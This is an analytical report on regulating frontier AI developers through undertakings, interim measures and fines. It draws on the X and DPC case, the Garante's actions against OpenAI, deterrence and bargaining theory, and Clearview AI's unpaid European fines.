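# Negotiated undertakings and penalties as tools for governing frontier AI developers

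## The tools, and how to tell whether one worked

A regulator that wants a company to change its conduct can bargain for a promise or impose a penalty. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator took the social media company X to court, and that same week X promised the court that it would stop using a set of European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Its Italian counterpart fined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, €15 million later that year, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

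These two cases are not enough to show that promises work better than penalties. The Rome court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). It ruled only that the case belonged to another country's regulator. X's promise became permanent in September 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024), but it covered only posts from a period of about twelve weeks.

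Authorities that deal with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice. The basic unit of bargaining is the undertaking, a specific promise about future conduct that a company gives to a regulator or court. A penalty is a sum that an authority or court imposes for breaking a law or an order. Most real cases involve something more complicated than either.

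### The authorities

A few bodies recur:

- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and has to ask a federal court for civil penalties.
- Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator, outside the EU system.
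- The Garante is Italy's data protection authority.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces competition law. Its AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.
- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the US states, and can sue companies under state law.

Ireland matters so much because big American technology companies chose it for their EU headquarters. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to one regulator, the "lead supervisory authority" of the country where it has its main establishment. That usually means its central administration in the EU, or the place where it takes the key decisions about personal data. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. The DPC therefore became these companies' lead regulator, as The Irish Times noted in *EU decision on Facebook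 oversight a blow to Irish Data Protection Commissioner*.

Someone in another EU country can still complain to their own country's authority, which forwards the complaint to the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Dublin and acts as go-between. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 2,189 cross-border complaints received since the GDPR took effect in 2018. The DPC leads on 1,927 of them, or 88%, and about two thirds of those reached it through another country's authority. The other authorities have a part in deciding such cases, through a procedure used for seven of the DPC's ten final decisions in 2025.

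ADVANT Nctm lists three exceptions. Another country's authority can keep a complaint that concerns people only in its own territory, take provisional measures in an emergency, and act where the lead authority declines the case. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national regulator may pursue it. If the company then opens an office in the EU during an investigation, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already issued its final decision. That rule undid the Italian fine. It also lets a company choose its regulator, within limits, even after an investigation has begun.

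All this applies only to data protection. The European Commission itself enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, wherever the developer has its office.

### From a pledge to a recall

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2003) contains most of the tools for EU competition cases. The FTC (2025) gives an overview of its own powers, and *Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026) covers the American court orders. The power to have an AI model withdrawn is newer and comes from *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission).

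| Tool | Who agrees or decides | Finding of a violation | Who enforces | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company, alone or with a government | None | No authority has a specific power | Criticism; possibly a deception case if the pledge misled consumers |
| Undertaking to a regulator | The company and the regulator | Usually none | The regulator, with its ordinary powers | A formal investigation or order |
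| Undertaking to a court | The company gives it and the court accepts it | None | The court | Contempt of court |
| Consent order (FTC) | The company and the FTC | None; the company need not admit liability | The FTC, through a federal court | A civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation |
| Consent decree | The company and the government, then a judge | Usually none | The court | Contempt, and possibly a new lawsuit |
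| Commitment decision (EU competition law) | The company offers terms; the European Commission makes them binding | None | The European Commission | A fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover, a periodic penalty, or a reopened case |
| Interim measure | An authority, or a court at its request | Provisional at most | Whoever made the order | In EU competition law, the same fine or periodic penalty; contempt if a court made the order |
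| Order to end a violation (EU competition law) | The European Commission | Yes | The European Commission | A periodic penalty |
| Penalty | An authority or a court | Yes, unless it is part of a settlement | The authority, often with a court's help | Debt recovery; repeated conduct usually needs a new case |
| Periodic penalty (EU competition law) | The European Commission | Rests on an earlier decision | The European Commission | The sum grows daily, by up to 5% of average daily turnover |
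| Withdrawal or recall of a model (AI Act) | The European Commission requests it | None required | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover |

Companies negotiate these undertakings under pressure from a regulator that is already preparing to act. Under the EU competition regulation, a company can offer commitments only once the European Commission intends to order an end to the company's conduct and has sent a preliminary assessment of its concerns. Similarly, the FTC needs "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law before charging it. The company can then sign a consent agreement without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to have a court review the order. The FTC normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final.

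An undertaking makes the authority's next case against the company easier. Under the EU regulation, the European Commission can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment without proving the original infringement. It can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or if the company supplied misleading information. A pledge gives an authority none of these advantages, which is the main reason to distinguish it from an undertaking even when the promised conduct is identical.

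Interim measures are attractive because they are fast. A full investigation can take years, and an AI developer can train and release a model in the meantime. Against X, the DPC used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when it sees an urgent need. X gave its undertaking before the court had made any such order.

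### Most cases mix the tools

A settlement can include a payment. Rijo recounts that in 2019 the US government and Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, negotiated an order that imposed a $5.7 million civil penalty and required the company to delete the data of children under 13 and to keep compliance records for ten years. *Beyond Fines, “Soft Enforcement” Rises*, the law firm A&O Shearman's review of the year, describes a 2025 case in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed an investigation into seven housebuilders without deciding whether they had broken the law. In return, the housebuilders made promises about what information they would share and agreed to pay roughly $132 million for affordable housing.

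Regulators also attach orders to fines. When the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 over transfers of European users' data to China, it ordered the company to suspend the transfers. In its decision against OpenAI, the Garante ordered a six-month public information campaign.

The effect of a fine often needs to be judged separately from the effect of the order that comes with it. Paying €530 million would not in itself have stopped TikTok's data transfers to China; the order targeted that conduct. The fine may still have made TikTok take the order seriously or deterred other companies, but each of those claims needs its own evidence. The same problem arises when a settlement includes both a promise and a payment, because an observer may credit the promise with an effect of the payment.

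### A four-part test

To compare cases as different as these, we can ask whether behaviour changed, whether the tool caused the change, whether anyone verified it, and whether it lasted.

A behaviour change means a dated change in a product, a practice or a governance rule that an outsider can observe. Paying a fine does not count, and neither does a statement that the company takes privacy seriously. The definition does include some small changes. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, in the EU in July 2025, it rewrote its notices to users on the Data Protection Commission's recommendation. A simple count of changes would give that rewrite the same weight as ceasing to train a model on a body of data, which is a much larger change.

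Cause is harder to establish, because companies change their products all the time, and they may be responding to customers or a different regulator, or carrying out a change they had already planned. The most persuasive pattern is a company refusing a regulator's request and later complying. The DPC told the court that X had turned down its requests to stop, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*, and the judge would not adjourn the case without an undertaking. LinkedIn's case is less clear. It told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train AI models on its European members' data, then narrowed the data it would use after the regulator raised concerns. The DPC credits its own intervention, and it is probably right, but outsiders never saw the first plan and cannot tell how much of it LinkedIn would have dropped anyway.

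The weakest form of verification is the company's own word. LinkedIn's case is slightly stronger because the DPC requires a report within five months of the start of training, though LinkedIn writes the report. A monitor is stronger still, because an outside person or firm checks compliance and reports to the authority. The drug company Vifor has a monitor for ten years under the promises it made to competition authorities. A regulator's decision to take no further action is not verification. The DPC said explicitly that it had neither approved LinkedIn's use of the data nor found it lawful.

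The length of a promise is a poor guide to whether a change in conduct lasted. FTC orders can run for twenty years, and Microsoft's 2025 commitments to the European Commission on its Teams software run for at least seven, but these figures only measure how long the duty lasts. Scope matters as much as length. X's undertaking is permanent, but it covers only posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024, as The Irish Times reported in *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). X could keep that promise and still train its next model on other posts. In many AI cases, it is too early to know whether a change has lasted.

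### Why raw success rates mislead

Scoring every case with this test would not by itself show which tool works better, because regulators settle different cases from the ones they fight, and that difference affects the results.

Settlements can succeed more often than fines even when the two tools work equally well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator has 100 disputes. In 80 of them the company has little at stake, and 90% of these companies will change their conduct whichever tool the regulator uses. The other 20 involve the core of the company's business, and only 30% of these companies will change, again with either tool. If the regulator settles the 80 and fines the 20, settlements succeed 90% of the time and fines 30%. The whole gap arises because the regulator used fines in the harder disputes.

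Real regulators sort cases in much this way. In 2025 the DPC notified its European counterparts of 163 amicable resolutions of cross-border complaints and issued ten final decisions. Its annual report describes amicable resolution as often the best outcome where the matter poses no risk to the individual, or where the two sides have simply misunderstood each other. The TikTok transfers fit neither description. The AI Office has made this sorting a policy. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical dialogue with developers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers, available since 2 August 2026, for cases where dialogue is not enough. If it keeps to that policy, it will fine only companies that dialogue has already failed to persuade.

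Other distortions also make undertakings look more effective relative to penalties. Companies agree most readily to undertakings that are easy to fulfil, including promises to do what they already planned. They fight when they expect to win, so contested fines are more likely to include the weak ones that courts strike down. Fines also fail in public, usually on appeal, while a broken undertaking may never come to light unless someone was checking. At least one effect could make penalties look better instead, since a regulator may save its formal decisions for the cases with the best evidence. It is hard to say how large any of these effects is.

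Sometimes there is almost no comparison group. By the 1980s, 97% of the US Justice Department's civil antitrust cases ended in consent decrees, according to a history that Rijo cites. The remaining 3% were presumably unusual, so we cannot use them to infer what would have happened if the government had fought the rest.

A better comparison tracks one company's conduct on one practice before the regulator acted, during the bargaining, and after any order or fine. If a company ignores a polite request but gives way under a formal threat, that is better evidence about the tools than a large number of settlements. There are few such sequences to study for AI. The Data Protection Commission described the action against X as the first of its kind by any lead authority under the GDPR (*The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024), and Bloomberg Government reported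 that the fine on OpenAI was the first under that law over generative AI (*OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024).

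## How penalties and bargains are supposed to change conduct

Economists assume that a company deciding whether to break a rule weighs what it would gain against what it may have to pay, allowing for the chance that it pays nothing. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, gave this idea its standard form, in which people offend when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and resources elsewhere. The same calculation limits what a regulator can get by bargaining, since a company has no reason to promise more than it expects to lose by refusing.

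### When a fine deters

The condition is simplest for an offender who cares only about average outcomes, whom economists call risk-neutral. A fine deters that offender when

p × F > G

where F is the fine, p is the chance of having to pay it, and G is the gain from the violation. Fines usually arrive long after the gain, and money due later is worth less today. If the company pays after t years and discounts future money at a yearly rate r, the condition becomes

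p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

A hypothetical AI developer can gain $400 million by skipping a legally required test and releasing a model four months early. The maximum fine is $900 million, and the company has a 25% chance of having to pay it, four years later. At a 10% discount rate, a $900 million fine due in four years is worth about $615 million today, and a quarter of that is about $154 million. Breaking the law therefore leaves the company about $246 million better off on average, even though the maximum fine is more than twice the gain from early release.

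To deter this company, the authority would have to raise the chance of payment to about 65%, or the legislature would have to raise the maximum fine to about $2.3 billion. Collecting the money sooner would help but would not be enough, because even an immediate fine would have an expected cost of only $225 million.

The chance of payment, p, depends on whether the authority notices the violation, proves it, and successfully defends its decision on appeal. Even if it has a 60% chance of noticing, a 70% chance of proving the case and a 60% chance of winning the appeal, p is only about 25%. The Italian fine on OpenAI failed on appeal.

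Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine is cheap. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government could save money without weakening deterrence by cutting detection and raising fines in proportion. Legal ceilings on fines, such as the AI Act's 3% of worldwide turnover, limit this approach. Once a fine reaches its ceiling, a regulator can add deterrence only by making payment more likely or the procedure faster.

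If the managers dislike risk, perhaps because they could lose their jobs over a huge fine, the fine deters more than p × F suggests. The formula also leaves out lost customers, unhappy staff and any order that comes with the fine. For some companies these may matter more than the money, so $154 million is best read as the deterrent value of the fine alone.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

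In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) studied how divorcing couples divide property and arrange custody. Probably fewer than 10% of divorcing American couples contested a dispute in court. The law still mattered to the rest, because the rules a judge would apply if talks failed shaped what each spouse could demand.

The hypothetical developer is in a similar position. Suppose that fighting the authority would cost it $20 million in legal fees. Refusing to bargain would then cost it about $174 million on average, so the company would accept only an undertaking that costs no more than that. If each month of delay costs it $100 million, it would promise to hold the model back for at most about seven weeks, well short of the four months that the test requires.

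If the authority also has a 50% chance of winning an interim measure that removes the whole $400 million gain, the expected cost of refusing rises by $200 million. This lifts the ceiling to about $374 million, or nearly four months of delay. Doubling the maximum fine would have added only $154 million. The $374 million figure assumes that the company faces the same risk of a fine whether or not the release is stopped. If stopping the release also removed that risk, the ceiling would be about $297 million.

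Weak penalties therefore weaken bargains too, because a company that knows the regulator's fines rarely stick risks little by refusing a deal. A fast interim measure can matter more than a large fine. The case against X fits this account, since X gave way only after the regulator went to court.

Bargains can also fail because the two sides judge the odds of a fine differently. If the developer put its chance of paying the fine at 10%, it would accept an undertaking costing no more than about $81 million, even if the authority was sure the true chance was 25%. Such disagreements probably lead to some of the fights between regulators and companies.

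### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the conduct it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found this when they studied late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents who came ten or more minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, against a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The six centres dropped the fine after week 16, and the other four never imposed one.

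| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups at the day-care centres doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them. The first is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents who were often late had to worry about an unknown consequence, such as the centre expelling their child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and still believed this after the centres dropped the fine. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed late as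 doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once there was a charge, they saw a service that they could buy as often as they liked.

The day-care study does not show that fines on large companies backfire. The fine was less than an hour's pay for a babysitter, parents knew that the staff would always notice lateness, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced it. The explanation based on norms probably applies poorly to large companies. A company with a legal department already treats many rules as costs, so a fine would destroy less goodwill, although individual engineers may feel differently.

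The explanation based on information applies better to AI developers. Before a regulator's first case in a new field, a developer may not know whether to expect a warning or a ban. If the case ends in a modest fine, every developer learns something about how severe the regulator is willing to be. A published maximum fine reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. A study of ten day-care centres cannot show that AI developers react this way, but the possibility is a reason for regulators to keep a harsher sanction than a fine available.

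### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, built a theory of enforcement around that reserve. They picture a regulator's tools as a pyramid, with persuasion, the most often used, at the base and the harshest and rarest sanctions at the top. The regulator starts low, moves up if the company does not respond, and comes back down when it does. Ayres and Braithwaite call this strategy tit-for-tat, a term from game theory, and describe it as "provokable but forgiving".

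They also argue that the tougher the sanctions at the top, the less often a regulator will need them. The worked example shows why this could be true, since the threat of an interim measure raised the company's ceiling by $200 million without a court having to grant one. The AI Office's policy of starting with technical dialogue follows the same pattern, and on this theory its success depends on whether developers believe the office will go further.

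The pyramid is hard to use in practice because escalating takes time, which a regulator facing a fast-moving developer may not have, and because the regulator must first know whether the company is cooperating. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what theories of this kind offer a regulator that struggles to detect violations and to send its inspectors where they are needed. Until someone finds a violation, the pyramid offers little help to a regulator that cannot see inside a company.

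### What a bargain can achieve

The most obvious attraction of a promise is that it can take effect within days. In the worked example, the fine arrives four years after the release, when the model is probably obsolete. *Commitments in Antitrust* (Choné, Souam and Vialfont, 2012) includes the benefit of speed in a mathematical model of competition cases. In the model, a company that offers commitments stops the harmful practice at once, whereas one that chooses a trial continues it in the meantime, and some guilty companies win. Commitments therefore benefit consumers by ending the practice sooner and by avoiding those wrong verdicts.

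The company also knows things the authority does not. Suppose the authority in the worked example wants the full four-month delay, which would cost the company $400 million. The company's engineers may know that disabling one feature, at a cost of $50 million, would remove most of the danger. With a ceiling of $174 million, the company would refuse the delay but agree to disable the feature, so a bargain could produce an improvement that the threat of a fine would not.

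The same knowledge would let the company offer a fix that looks good but does little. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a partial answer called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, the authority publicly approves them, and the authority enforces them if the company does not. This uses the company's knowledge, but the authority must still judge whether the rules are good.

Finally, a bargain can commit a company to specific actions, such as deleting a dataset, delaying a release or admitting an auditor. A fine only requires payment, though Becker saw a merit in this: fines transfer money from the offender to everyone else, so unlike prisons they cost society almost nothing. An order can also require specific actions, but the authority can strike a bargain without first proving a violation, and the company can help design a remedy that fits its product.

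### What a bargain gives up

Quick settlements weaken deterrence. Choné and colleagues model how this happens, and an example with invented numbers illustrates it. The example has three equal periods, no discounting and a fine of $900 million. In the first period, a company decides whether to begin a harmful practice. In the second, the authority has a 50% chance of catching it. If the case goes to trial, there is a 50% chance that it ends in a fine and a ban in the third period.

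If trial is the only option, the threat deters companies that would gain less than about $82 million per period. Companies that would gain more go ahead. If the authority catches them, those with gains between $82 million and $300 million would rather stop at once in return for immunity from the fine than go to trial. Those with gains above $300 million prefer to go to trial.

If the authority instead always accepts a promise to stop, a company with a gain of $50 million, which the threat of trial used to deter, can start the practice, keep the first period's profit, and stop without paying a penalty if it is caught. The authority ends the middle group's practices sooner, but more companies with small gains now break the law.

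Choné and colleagues find that this exchange is worthwhile when consumer harm rises with the company's gain. The new offenders then do relatively little harm and the ones that stop early would have done more, so the authority should use commitments. If companies with larger gains do less harm, for example because they become more efficient and pass some savings on to customers, the authority should insist on trials.

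Sticking to the best policy is difficult. Once a case is open, it is too late to deter that company, and a quick promise looks better than years of litigation. The authority is therefore tempted to settle even where it had planned to litigate, and companies can foresee this. Choné, Souam and Vialfont (2014) conclude in *On the optimal use of commitment decisions under European competition law* that the best policy generally breaks down unless the authority can credibly bind itself in advance.

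Bargaining also limits the terms to what the company will accept, and a company that makes the first offer can get even more favorable terms. Polo and Rey (2022), in *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments*, model a company that knows whether its practice is harmful and an authority that is unsure. The company offers the smallest commitment that the authority would prefer to an investigation.

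That commitment can be small. Suppose the authority is certain that a practice is harmful, but an investigation would prove it only half the time and would cost a tenth as much as the harm. On average, investigating would leave half the harm in place, and its cost would bring the total loss to 60% of the harm. The authority does just as well by accepting a promise that removes only 40% of the harm, so the company has no reason to offer more. Making settlement cheaper would let the company offer even less, because the authority would save more by not investigating.

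Polo and Rey find that adding commitments to the authority's tools weakens enforcement when a practice is likely to be harmful. The authority investigates less often, and more companies risk the practice. The results are mixed for practices that are less likely to be harmful, because the authority would seldom have investigated them anyway. In a 2024 revision, they considered a different rule under which the authority proposes the terms. That rule did better than both the current EU system and a system without commitments wherever enforcement was worthwhile. In the worked example, an authority that proposed the terms could aim for something close to the company's $174 million ceiling.

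Both models are of competition law, and both assume that companies keep their promises perfectly. If a company can break an undertaking without being detected, its promise is worth less than the models suggest, and the authority should demand more or pay for someone to check compliance.

A settlement also leaves the law unclear. *How should antitrust laws be enforced?* (2022), a Toulouse School of Economics question-and-answer page on Polo and Rey's work, lists the lack of precedent and transparency among critics' concerns. Polo and Rey cite figures showing that 27 of the European Commission's 47 decisions on abuse of market power from 2004 to 2013 closed with commitments. Those 27 decisions found no violation, so other companies learned less about what the law prohibits. This matters more in a new field such as AI, which has few earlier rulings to rely on. Fighting a case does not guarantee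 a precedent either, as the Italian case against OpenAI showed.

The last danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the cooperation they recommend makes this more likely, since the same officials and companies repeatedly meet in private. Their remedy is "tripartism", giving citizens' groups enough power to act as a third party to regulation. They think some forms of capture can benefit the public, but Braithwaite warns in *responsive regulation* that without a third party, "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power".

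When an AI developer and a regulator agree on terms, the people whose data the developer uses, or whom its model might harm, are in much the same position as the children in the divorces Mnookin and Kornhauser describe. Parents bargained over custody, and the judge was supposed to protect the children, who took no part in the bargaining. In practice, judges had little time or independent information and usually approved whatever the parents brought them. In an English study that Mnookin and Kornhauser cite, courts changed where the child would live in only 0.6% of uncontested cases.

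## Fines on AI companies: OpenAI in Italy and Clearview AI

If deterrence theory is right, an immediate interim measure can change a company's behavior more than a larger fine that arrives years later. Italy offers a rare test because its data protection authority, the Garante, used both tools against OpenAI over ChatGPT. It forced ChatGPT offline in the spring of 2023 and let it return on conditions, then fined OpenAI in late 2024 for many of the same failings.

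### The 2023 suspension

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and part of subscribers' payment card details. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation, according to its decision on the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It soon had more serious concerns. OpenAI seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not told people it was doing so. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's rules excluded them.

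On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data, including data about non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
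| Let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI got from third parties | 30 April | Put up a form for European users |
| Let people correct false output about them or, if that was technically impossible, have the data erased | 30 April | Accepted erasure requests; said it was still researching correction |
| Show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
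| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest" instead, a ground that does not require consent |
| Let users opt out of training on their own conversations | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users' ages and keep out minors | 30 April | Blocked anyone who gave an age under 13; asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
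| Submit a plan for verifying ages, to be running by 30 September | 31 May | Sent a list of options, then chose an outside company, Yoti, on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian mass media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

In *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, the Garante said it would lift the order only if OpenAI met the conditions due by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met all seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, 29 days after the emergency order. DW reported that the Garante welcomed it back "with enhanced transparency and rights for European users".

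These changes were dated and public, and the order probably caused most of them, since OpenAI had run ChatGPT for four months without them and then made them in the 17 days after it received the list. But they were modest. OpenAI kept training on personal data, and the age check relied on the age users typed in. The Garante also accepted less than it had asked for on two points, since OpenAI could not correct false statements and did not keep out all minors.

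OpenAI probably moved so fast to show that it could satisfy a regulator before other countries copied Italy's ban. Italy was the first to act, but authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations that spring, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Italian revenue can hardly have been the reason. When the fine came, OpenAI called it nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* (2024). That implies revenue of somewhat more than €750,000.

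Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the same pressure with pushing OpenAI and other developers to establish themselves in Europe. The dates only partly support this for OpenAI, which incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The pressure may still have hastened the subsidiary's later recognition as OpenAI's European base.

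The conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return went less smoothly. For the media campaign, OpenAI counted an interview with its chief technology officer in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, notices in two papers, a page on its own website and a planned video. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI offered television and radio messages, but the Garante replied in June that the plans fell below its expectations, and the campaign it wanted never ran. This condition was vaguer than the others, and OpenAI could not meet it with a technical change such as a new web form. OpenAI also had less to lose by then, because its service was already back online. The Garante had kept the right to intervene again but did not use it. It might well have got the campaign if it had required it before ChatGPT could return.

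The same kind of interim measure had a different result with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that gained millions of downloads within days. In early 2025, the Garante restricted the use of Italians' data by the two companies behind it. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and attributes it to the companies' failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. An interim measure can therefore remove a product from a market without improving it, and whether the product improves depends on how much the company wants to return.

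### The fine and its annulment

The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced the €15 million fine on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach, identify a legal basis for training before starting it, inform people properly and verify ages. It also penalised OpenAI for not running the 2023 media campaign, and ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

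OpenAI appealed, which automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the judge also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision and cancelled the guarantee. Each side paid its own legal costs because the questions were new.

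The court based its decision on jurisdiction. OpenAI had no EU office, and so no lead regulator, when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and became its lead regulator. This was three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings and more than eight months before it decided them.

The Garante responded by passing the violations that were still going on in February 2024 to Ireland and keeping those that were already over. In its view, the authority competent at the time of a finished violation should punish it.

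The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected the distinction between finished and continuing violations. The rule that moves a pending case to a new lead authority comes from a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that such questions concern "mainly" continuing violations. She reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also argued that if jurisdiction depended on whether a violation was finished, a court would have to examine the merits of a case to find out who was allowed to hear it, and several authorities could end up with pieces of the same case. Other European authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

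The judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including its arguments on the size of the fine and the legal basis for training.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga think the court was wrong. Their paper *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that the court showed that Italy had lost jurisdiction over the case but not that Ireland had gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment at the time of the conduct in question. OpenAI's 72 hours to report the data breach, for example, ran out on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated its Irish company. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority in Europe can now punish the failure to report. ADVANT Nctm, by contrast, presumes that the DPC will take up the open questions. Christakis and Monga would like the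 EU's Court of Justice to decide whether a lead authority's power covers conduct that ended before the company was established in its country.

They also worry that other companies will copy the sequence. A dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop every case at once by opening one a month before the first fine was due. This is a real weakness, but the establishment must be genuine, and it gives the company a permanent regulator for everything it does afterwards. The court also left alone national authorities' emergency powers, which worked in 2023.

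It is unclear whether the Garante appealed. In March 2026 it said that it could not decide until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. In June, PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported that the Garante might still go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. The Garante published its annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), on 2 July, and the report's summary mentions neither the judgment nor an appeal. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment. There is no public sign of an appeal, but the annual report covers the Garante's work in 2025, so its omission of one is only weak evidence that the Garante did not appeal.

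The suspension led to more observable change than the fine did. Within a month, it had led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check. The fine resulted in no payment or media campaign, and no one has traced any change in ChatGPT to it. OpenAI had already made most of the changes at issue when the Garante announced the fine.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fine was meant to punish past conduct and warn others. Fear of a later fine may also have made OpenAI more cooperative in April 2023. Still, if other developers learned anything about fines from the case, they probably learned that they can survive one by contesting it.

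### Was it the only one?

In 2025 the Garante also fined Luka €5 million. Luka is the American developer of Replika, a chatbot that uses generative AI to converse as a virtual friend or partner. The Garante found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had informed them poorly, and had no effective way to keep out children. Because of this fine, it is too broad to call the OpenAI decision Europe's only final enforcement of the GDPR against generative AI, as commentators often do.

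The Replika case had the same two stages as OpenAI's. The Garante issued an emergency order in February 2023 and imposed the fine more than two years later. Luka had introduced age checks in the meantime, but the Garante judged them deficient. In July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante also imposed a €158,000 fine on the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The Garante objected to the company's privacy notice, its protection of minors, and its delay in assessing risks and appointing an EU representative.

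Cross-Border Data Forum more carefully calls the decision the only final one about the period when companies launched generative AI to the public, which it defines as ChatGPT's first months, from November 2022 to March 2023. The Garante also assessed Replika as it stood in February 2023, within that period, but the claim holds if it means the launch of ChatGPT. No other European authority had issued a final decision on that launch by March 2026, although one had privately said that its own was ready.

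Only the narrow version matters for frontier AI developers, because Luka and Character.AI run companion apps and neither trains the most capable general-purpose models. Europe's only final decision on the launch of a frontier developer's chatbot no longer stands.

### Clearview AI and the fines it ignored

OpenAI got its fine overturned in court, but Clearview AI has mostly not gone to court over its own fines. The New York company copies photographs of faces from websites and social media without asking the people in them, turns each face into a numerical template, and sells police forces a tool that matches a new photograph against the collection. Five European regulators fined it over the same database and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in their countries and to delete what it held.

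| Regulator | Announced | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (Garante) | March 2022 | €20 million | No public sign of payment |
| United Kingdom (ICO) | May 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal overturned it in 2023; a higher one revived the case in 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No public sign of payment |
| France (CNIL) | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
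| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview did not lodge an objection; no public sign of payment |

The EU penalties total about €96 million. The French regulator tried hardest to enforce its order, giving Clearview two months to comply and adding a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. Clearview still sent no proof of compliance, presumably because a company that does not intend to pay a €20 million fine has little reason to fear owing €25 million.

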